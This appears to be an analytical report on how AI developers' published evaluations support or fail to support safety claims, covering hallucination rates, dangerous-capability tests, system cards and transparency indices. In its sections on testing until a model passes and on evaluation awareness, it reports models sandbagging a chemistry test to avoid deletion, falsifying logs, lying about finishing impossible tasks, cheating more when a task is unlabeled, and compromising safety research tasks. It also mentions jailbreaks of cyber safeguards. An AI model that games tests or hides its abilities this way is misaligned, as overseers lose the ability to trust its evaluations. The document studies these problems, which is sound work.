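| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model with a high rate can still give few wrong answers overall, because the rate leaves out the questions it got right. The most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. If a model with that accuracy gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, it would be wrong on 10.5% of all questions. A model that answered only 40% correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest would be wrong on just 6.6%, but it would be much less useful.

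Developers publish hallucination rates, including unflattering ones. *Nobody's Perfect* recounts that in 2025 OpenAI reported rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini on PersonQA, its in-house test of facts about people. The launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2% on another internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures briefly became 2% and 9.4% during the revisions of September 3, before OpenAI restored the originals.

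OpenAI's 4.2% and the 51% that Artificial Analysis (2026) measured for the same model can both be correct. The tests use different questions, and the 51% covers only questions that Astra failed to answer correctly, which may not be true of OpenAI's figure. Both tests show a large improvement over Sol, which is some reason to believe that the improvement is real. But a customer who saw only the launch post would think that Astra makes things up far less often than a customer who saw only the outside test would.

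The system card does little to reconcile them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that it gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. That number matters because the rate is so low. With 100 questions, the margin of error on 4.2% would be about plus or minus 4 points, wide enough to cover both the figure OpenAI published and the one it withdrew. With 2,000 questions, it would be less than 1 point, and the difference between 4.2% and 2% would need an explanation.

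## Claims that a model is safe enough to release

A developer wants its model to score high in a launch post, but often needs a low score to argue that the model is safe to release. The safety argument relies on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Readers therefore have reason to suspect that these scores are too low, rather than too high. For example, a token limit cut GPT-5.4's score on a cybersecurity quiz to 0.3%. That score would have embarrassed OpenAI in a launch table, but in a safety report it would look like good news, and the company would have less reason to look for the fault.

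The safety argument has four premises:

1. The test drew out what a capable user could achieve with the model.
2. The result lies below a threshold that the developer set in advance.
3. The threshold marks the point where real danger begins.
4. The developer released the same model that it tested.

If all four hold, the model is safe to release as far as that one danger goes. If one fails, the model may still be harmless, but the low score doesn't show that it is. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reaches that conclusion about the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June of that year. Developers' reports have changed since then, though some of the complaints still apply.

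### Drawing out what the model can do

Poor testing can easily produce a low score. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested them on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman found no explanation of why.

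Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's original results on these tests therefore didn't support its conclusion that the model wasn't dangerous, though according to Stein-Perlman that conclusion was true.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher figure is usually the right one for a safety argument, because an attacker can discard failed attempts. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at each task, reasoning that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved to succeed much more often. Allowing several attempts makes more sense for hacking than for biology, where a failed attempt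 can waste weeks of work.

Stein-Perlman admits cherry-picking these examples, so they can't support the post's broader claim that companies' reported results are "substantially—sometimes massively" below their models' true abilities. But they do show that a low score needs to come with evidence of good elicitation.

Developers reply that every test gives only a lower bound, and that they can allow for this by leaving a margin below the threshold or by asking outsiders to try harder to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an example of the second approach. OpenAI gave AISI a version of the model that refused fewer cyber requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide its skill. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on a single attempt and solved 90.5% of the tasks when given five. The card also reports AISI's observation that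 performance was still rising at the largest token budget, which means AISI hadn't found the model's limit. OpenAI responded by extending its cyber safeguards.

### A threshold set in advance

Two of Stein-Perlman's cases concern the second premise. In the report for o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 scored so high that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below its "high" risk threshold and did not say what result would have put it above.

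Anthropic claimed to have ruled out dangerous cyber ability in Claude Opus 4. One of the main indicators was performance on three simulated networks, two of which the older Sonnet 3.7 had already passed. Anthropic reported no score for Opus 4, only that it "achieved generally higher performance" on all three. Readers can't tell from this what level would have counted as dangerous or how close Opus 4 came to it.

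A company that chooses the threshold after seeing the score can always find one that the model stays under. It can also change its mind about which tests count. In the report for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, a valid way to rule out danger. The Claude 4 report used the benchmark again without mentioning the earlier judgment.

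The developers' best reply is that fixed thresholds are brittle. A company that commits to a score a year ahead may discover that a third of the test is broken, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro, and it would be silly to base a release decision on that score. But a company can publish in advance which results would worry it without promising to act on them automatically, and it can explain why if it changes its mind.

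In 2026, it could still be unclear how a test score related to a safety threshold. OpenAI defines its "high" threshold for AI self-improvement as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. In one test in the GPT-5.5 card, the model debugs 41 real problems from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, but the card doesn't explain whether a mid-career engineer would do better or worse. A harder test gives more convincing evidence that the model is below the threshold. It uses 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day, and the best of the models tested solved 5.8%. However, the sentence that rules out high capability refers to GPT-5.4 Thinking instead of GPT-5.5, presumably because it was copied from the previous card and not corrected.

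### STREAM and three model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist of what a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, and what results would rule the danger in or out
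- how the developer built and graded the test
- the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the elicitation
- the scores, with their uncertainty
- how people do on the same test
- what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a developer could describe a useless test perfectly and get full marks. If some details would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

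Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of the people behind the standard, then used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to grade the spring 2025 reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the three graded independently, and then all three settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. The table gives some of the results.

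| What STREAM asks for | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example question and answer | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Concrete results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

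The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and no report met the other seven even partly. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. The first two premises of the safety argument depend on the three criteria at the top of the table, which are harder to meet. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they combined into a verdict.

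The missing details could change what a reader concludes. OpenAI tested o3 on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggests that nothing had changed. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must select every correct option. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden.

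Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison was uneven on the virology test, where the experts had taken the harder version. Even so, including expert scores would give readers a very different idea of the risk than a comparison with earlier Gemini models alone.

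The three reports came out before the standard did, so they couldn't have followed it. The comparison also isn't a guide to reports from late 2026. Reports seemed to Reed and colleagues to have become more detailed over time.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Even if a developer elicits the model's capabilities well and reports every result, the third premise still requires a link between test scores and real danger. Benchmarks are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that can't answer virology questions is unlikely to help a beginner much, but one that answers them better than an expert may not either, because laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

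Studies of people can measure this directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, the models whose reports Reed and colleagues graded. All of them ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

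Between June and August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Each worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy, and participants received goals but no instructions. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the graders didn't know which group each sample came from.

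Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the study's main measure. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people than the internet group completing the step at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

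These results do not show that AI gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were only nine successes in all. The study therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Modest help is the most likely explanation, though a slight hindrance is possible and a huge effect is hard to reconcile with the data.

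The study could have understated the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. It could also have overstated the danger, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and because the grading was blind, it is hard to see how a funder could have biased the result.

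The trial may be only a partial guide to the models of December 2026. Some of what held the novices back may not have changed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. But the models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and better models can be expected to make these mistakes less often. Users are also getting more practice, and developers are connecting models to specialized tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

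Timing makes this hard to fix. Nearly six months passed between the last session and the paper. The models also changed during the eight weeks, with GPT-5 arriving on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such studies, who described the same difficulty in several fields. Using one model version throughout a study keeps the conditions constant, but most people have stopped using that version by the time the results appear. A trial like this is too slow to repeat before every release. It could be more useful for calibrating the benchmarks, by showing what score a model reaches before beginners start to succeed.

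### Which model, with which safeguards

The fourth premise needs checking because outside testers often work on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during development. For GPT-5.5, AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research each tested what OpenAI calls a "representative" checkpoint, and readers have to trust that description. OpenAI also sells GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with more computing power used in parallel on each request. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could matter. This approach is reasonable for questions such as whether the model is polite to users, but it needs more care for dangerous abilities because extra computing power tends to raise scores.

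Whether the tested system matches the released one matters most when a developer relies on safeguards. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a successful attack on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration fault, so AISI couldn't verify that the final set worked. AISI's published evidence therefore comes from a system with weaker safeguards than the one OpenAI released, and it gives little indication of how large the difference is.

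Arguments that a model is safe to release rely more on safeguards than they did in early 2025. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having high capability in biology and chemistry, so it no longer claims the model is unable to help a would-be attacker and instead argues that safeguards will prevent this. Stein-Perlman's complaint about o3 is therefore out of date for biology, because a company that concedes a capability doesn't need to explain how it ruled that capability out. Later cards are also more detailed. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has about 11 pages each on tests of biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities, and includes outside tests by AISI and Apollo.

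### Testing until the model passes

Developers usually test a model repeatedly before deciding whether to release it, adjusting the training or the filters when they find problems. This improves the model, but it also makes passing the final test weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and that a test catches 90% of the flawed ones and passes all the sound ones. If $f$ is the share of models with the flaw, the chance that a passing model has it is

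$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{f\,P(\text{pass}\mid\text{flaw})}{f\,P(\text{pass}\mid\text{flaw})+(1-f)\,P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}$$

With $f$ at 0.5, this comes to 9%. Suppose the developers then adjust the 450 models that failed until they pass, and half of the adjustments remove the flaw while the other half only stop it from showing up on this test. All 1,000 models now pass, and 275 of them, or 27.5%, are flawed. The adjustments have reduced the share of flawed models from 50%, but a pass no longer helps distinguish flawed models from sound ones, because every model passes.

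Developers can answer that they don't train on the test questions and that they use new scenarios each time they test for a kind of behavior. This should raise the share of repairs that are real, but a model can also learn what a whole family of tests looks like. A better answer is to hold back a second test and not use it to adjust the model. If that test catches 90% of the remaining flawed models, including those whose flaw the first test can no longer detect, the chance that a model passing both is flawed falls below 4%. Once the developer starts making adjustments in response to the second test, the model can learn to pass that one too without being repaired.

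OpenAI has published an example in which it is hard to tell why a model's behavior improved. In one scenario, a model under pressure can falsify a log. A version of o3 from before safety training misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, and the released version did so in 0.7%. Between the two versions, the share of runs in which the model reasoned about how someone might be grading or overseeing it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

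OpenAI reports that the safeguards in GPT-5.5's final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its outside testers had found and confirmed. That shows OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about. Testing by a new team of attackers would provide better evidence of how many remain.

METR writes in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of bad behavior, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary tests before release can't settle whether such a model behaves better or has learned to hide bad behavior, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. Without that access, no model could be shown to be safe, because both good and bad test results would be reasons for concern.

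### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model could sandbag (deliberately do badly) on a test of ability, or behave better on a test of conduct than it would in ordinary use.

Models have sandbagged in experiments. OpenAI and Apollo gave o3 a chemistry test and a note that developers would delete models that scored high. In at least one run, o3 worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing set. The scenario was artificial, and nobody has shown that a model got through a real release decision by sandbagging. But the safety argument relies on low scores, and sandbagging is another way a model can produce them.

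Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 are encouraging but hard to interpret. It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's tests that didn't sandbag at all on these tasks. On one task, it scored 99.6% despite an incentive to score below 50%. However, in 52% of those runs it showed signs of suspecting an alignment test, and it sometimes identified the test as one for sandbagging. It never showed such signs in runs without the incentive. The 99.6% score therefore shows that GPT-5.5 didn't hide its ability when it had grounds to think it was being tested for sandbagging, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a test it didn't recognize.

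Across Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 22.1% of runs, compared with 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Models may suspect a test much more often than they say so. O'Brien cites AISI's results from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, in which the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test would therefore remove very few.

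A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognizes a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. If testers observe bad behavior in a share $b$ of all runs, the rate in the runs where the model didn't recognize the test is

$$\frac{b}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is 80%, an observed rate of 1% would mean a rate of 5% when the model thinks the situation is real. This assumption is pessimistic, and GPT-5.5 didn't fit it. On one of Apollo's tests, it lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of runs, far more often than the two older models did.

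Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior seems to depend on the model and the situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehavior, and adding such reasoning reduced it. It treats this as direct evidence that awareness affects safety results. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

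*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test of Claude models in a scenario that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the top said that the task was part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Someone who had used only the labeled version would have concluded that Fable 5.2 seldom cheats in this scenario. The work took a couple of days and covered one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

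Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. These results suggest that a model's beliefs about what the testers want affect its behavior more than whether it recognizes the test, and that safety scores can understate as well as overstate how safely a model behaves in real use.

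A good safety score on a test that the model recognized supports only a narrow claim, that the model behaves well when it recognizes a test. To support a broader claim, a developer has to show either that the model mistook the test for real use or that recognizing the test made no difference to its behavior. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) helps with the first by measuring how reliably models spot tests and how easy each benchmark is to spot. A developer could print that figure beside the safety score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes fixed tests as only one of several methods, alongside monitoring of real use inside the company, simulated deployments and audits in which people try to make the model misbehave.

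## Missing documents and results outsiders cannot check

Sometimes a developer publishes no safety scores, so readers have none to dispute. More often a document exists but omits details that readers need, such as how many attempts the model had. Other documents run to hundreds of pages but contain results that nobody outside the company can reproduce, because the test, the harness or the model is private. Critics tend to call all of these problems a lack of transparency, but the remedies differ. Developers can fix a missing document or detail by writing more, but that doesn't help outsiders check a result they have no means of reproducing.

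### GPT-5.4 Pro

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in two forms, Thinking and the much more expensive Pro, and published a system card only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a colleague (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and cyberattacks. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art".)

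The testers discovered the problem by accident. While testing another company's model, they mistakenly ran the biology benchmark LAB-Bench on the older GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. Pro scored a surprisingly high 78.3% on questions about scientific figures without using tools, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 scored with them. When they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either. Their best guess was that Pro had been the leading model in areas of biology open to misuse during the eight weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, but a test of reading figures is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

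They based their argument about GPT-5.4 Pro on the capability scores in OpenAI's launch post. Pro outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on four of the five benchmarks they compared, once by a tenth of a point, so they predicted that it would also outscore them on virology tests. The prediction was plausible, but they had no virology scores for Pro.

The post's title claims more than its evidence supports. The post reports finding no published safety results for Pro but accepts that OpenAI may have tested it privately, so it does not prove that OpenAI ran no safety tests on Pro. It considers it unlikely that any private tests were as thorough as those in the Thinking card. It also calls a catastrophe very unlikely, largely because OpenAI's filters against dangerous requests would cover Pro as well.

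A long correction, added at the top after readers commented, says that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro and that other people had complained about it before. It adds that Pro probably wasn't a separate model. According to one commenter, Pro most likely runs the same model several times on each question and picks the best answer. The commenter inferred, partly from a statement about o3-pro, that OpenAI reasons Pro must be safe if the underlying model is safe with any software a user puts around it.

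Whether that reasoning holds depends on how OpenAI scored the underlying model. The notes to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describe how the company scored several cyber tests. On its simulated networks, OpenAI counts a scenario as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. That score already allows for a system that picks the best of up to 16 answers, since such a system can't succeed if every attempt fails. On CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into websites, OpenAI reports the average success rate of a single attempt, which could well understate what Pro can do.

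In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported testing the Pro version separately on biology because the ordinary version was near the "high" threshold and parallel computing could raise the score. Mahajan and a colleague point out that outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro also needed separate testing. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI at least stated its policy of testing Pro separately only in certain cases. Mowshowitz thinks this is fine in most cases, but a card should still explain, for each dangerous ability, why a separate test was or wasn't necessary.

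### What a score should come with

Most leading models have a card, so critics more often complain about what the cards leave out. The STREAM checklist covers only chemical and biological tests, while two projects with confusingly similar names cover evaluations in general.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on the reporting of evaluations and designed a short summary sheet. On it, a developer should list the languages and the types of input and output it tested, such as text and images. For each ability, the developer should give the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method. It should report safety results in the same way, and the sheet has space for outside risk assessments. The developer should also provide a way to dispute a claim, name the team that handles disputes and say how long an answer will take.

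The researchers tried to fill in the sheet for three models from public documents. Alibaba advertised in its launch post for Qwen3-4B, a small model, that it was trained in 119 languages, but did not specify which ones it had tested. The researchers looked up each benchmark and counted 63 tested languages. They found no safety results for the model. Google mentioned a review by an internal safety committee in its launch post for Gemini Flash 2.0 but gave none of the committee's findings.

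OLMo 2, an open model, came with better documentation, but its safety score of 80.6% was a single average over six datasets. Five scores of 96% and one below 4% would give the same average, and a customer who cared about the sixth dataset could not tell from the average that the model had done badly on it.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and three cases are too few to show how common the problems are. The second project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It gathers information that is already public, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis.

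The system flags four things about each result, without grading it: whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different setups or testers disagree.

At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, was missing for 93.9%. Every result on tests of agents lacked a description of the agent's plan and limits. The median benchmark had about three of the 28 documentation fields that the researchers looked for, or 10.7%.

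A missing token limit is a serious omission, as GPT-5.4's ruined SecEval score showed. But some of these settings may be missing only from the database, which draws on leaderboards, test software and volunteers. It could easily miss a token limit given in a footnote on page 200 of a system card. This matters most for the harshest finding. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied 0.0%. The figure of exactly zero may partly reflect how the database collects its data.

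For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported results, and that party was usually someone other than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases in which more than one organization had reported the same metric. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. Still, the close agreement that Epoch found on GPQA Diamond may not be typical of other tests.

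### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, then averaged them within each area and averaged the area scores.

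| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− |

The grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models. It also depends on the company's position on AI laws, whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could therefore publish every test result it had and still lose marks for its lobbying.

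The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders can read the evidence but can't see how much the experts disagreed, so it's hard to know whether the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and OpenAI's 2.28 is meaningful. The institute assumes that companies' official reports are truthful because it can't verify them. The evidence only goes up to June 3, six days before Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

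The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers published in 2023 and 2024, worked more like a checklist. It had 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a developer disclosed, and the developer's score was the number it met. Anyone who disagreed with a score could check the indicators and recount. But a checklist gives a trivial disclosure the same point as a vital one, while a panel of experts can give the vital one more weight.

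### A 319-page card that outsiders can't reproduce

Anthropic earned the highest marks for openness, and its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is among the most detailed system cards. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the card and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers did not test the models.

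Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a summary of the full report, concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. This finding doesn't mean that anyone tried and got a lower score. Some results depend on Anthropic's internal test software, private evaluation methods, very large computing budgets, or settings that customers can't select. A large budget is the least troubling of these because a well-funded tester could match it, while outsiders can't start a test that requires private software.

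Two small corrections show how much readers have to take on trust. On June 25, Anthropic reported that the card had described a grading change for BenchCAD, a design benchmark, that was not applied in the runs behind the published scores. In April, the day after publishing the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to that model because an older model had produced it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both corrections, since outsiders without access to the test records would have struggled to find either mistake.

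Simula's most serious charge is that the card reports declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula gives three examples, and the charge fits some better than others.

The decline in handling conversations about suicide and self-harm is the weakest example, because the card's executive summary mentions it and says that new standing instructions for the model on Anthropic's website largely fixed it. Simula found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, but the executive summary highlights the best result yet on an outside benchmark of these attacks. Both can be true if the model did worse on other prompt injection tests, but someone who read only the summary would see only the good result.

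The charge is strongest for a result from AISI. Simula reports that the institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card's executive summary doesn't mention this increase and describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview. The section on AISI's testing starts on page 129. But Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% of tasks would matter much less than a rise from 10% to 70%.

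Simula also objects to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without users' knowledge. This was probably the first version of Anthropic's safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models. Two days after the card came out, Anthropic changed that safeguard to send flagged requests to an older Opus model instead. With a hidden reduction, outside testers could have published a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

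Even the visible version of the safeguards made testing difficult. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the makers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over in the middle of a task, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. Testers could avoid the safeguards by using Mythos 5, but only with Anthropic's approval. By the time Simula published its summary, a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down both models for everyone.

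Simula rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for providing more information about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors', although Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Simula found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card and considers most of its complaints common to the industry. Michael Riegler, who led the Simula review, and Ruchira Dhar, who led *EvalCards*, both co-wrote *Evaluation Cards* with many others. The agreement among these three sources that developers report too little is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

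### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. People without access had to judge the claim from what Anthropic published.

Some suspected that the claims were marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a skeptic who hadn't yet read all the write-ups but thought the model "smells overhyped". The skeptic didn't doubt some of the results, but reasonably wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. A company preparing to sell shares gains from a reputation for having a model too powerful to release. On the other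 hand, few companies advertise a product to businesses by calling it dangerous, and the company gives up revenue by not selling the model.

One of Anthropic's results shows why the test conditions matter. Mythos Preview had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, in a setup without some of the browser's defenses. It fully succeeded 72% of the time, nearly always by using the same two flaws, which developers have since fixed. With those two removed, it succeeded 4.4% of the time. Some commentators repeated the 72% figure without mentioning the 4.4%.

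AISI, which had access, soon supplied some independent evidence. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains on multi-step simulated attacks. But as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had announced together: finding flaws in software, and building attacks that exploit flaws someone has already found.

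Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had reported that the two models were about equal. Epoch says they had seen results either for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

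The index isn't fully independent of Anthropic. One of the four tests that contributed most to the jump is the company's own, and for that test Epoch used Anthropic's statement that the model had exploited every flaw. But AISI's simulated networks and two newer benchmarks also contributed a lot, so the claim of a large jump in exploitation looks sound.

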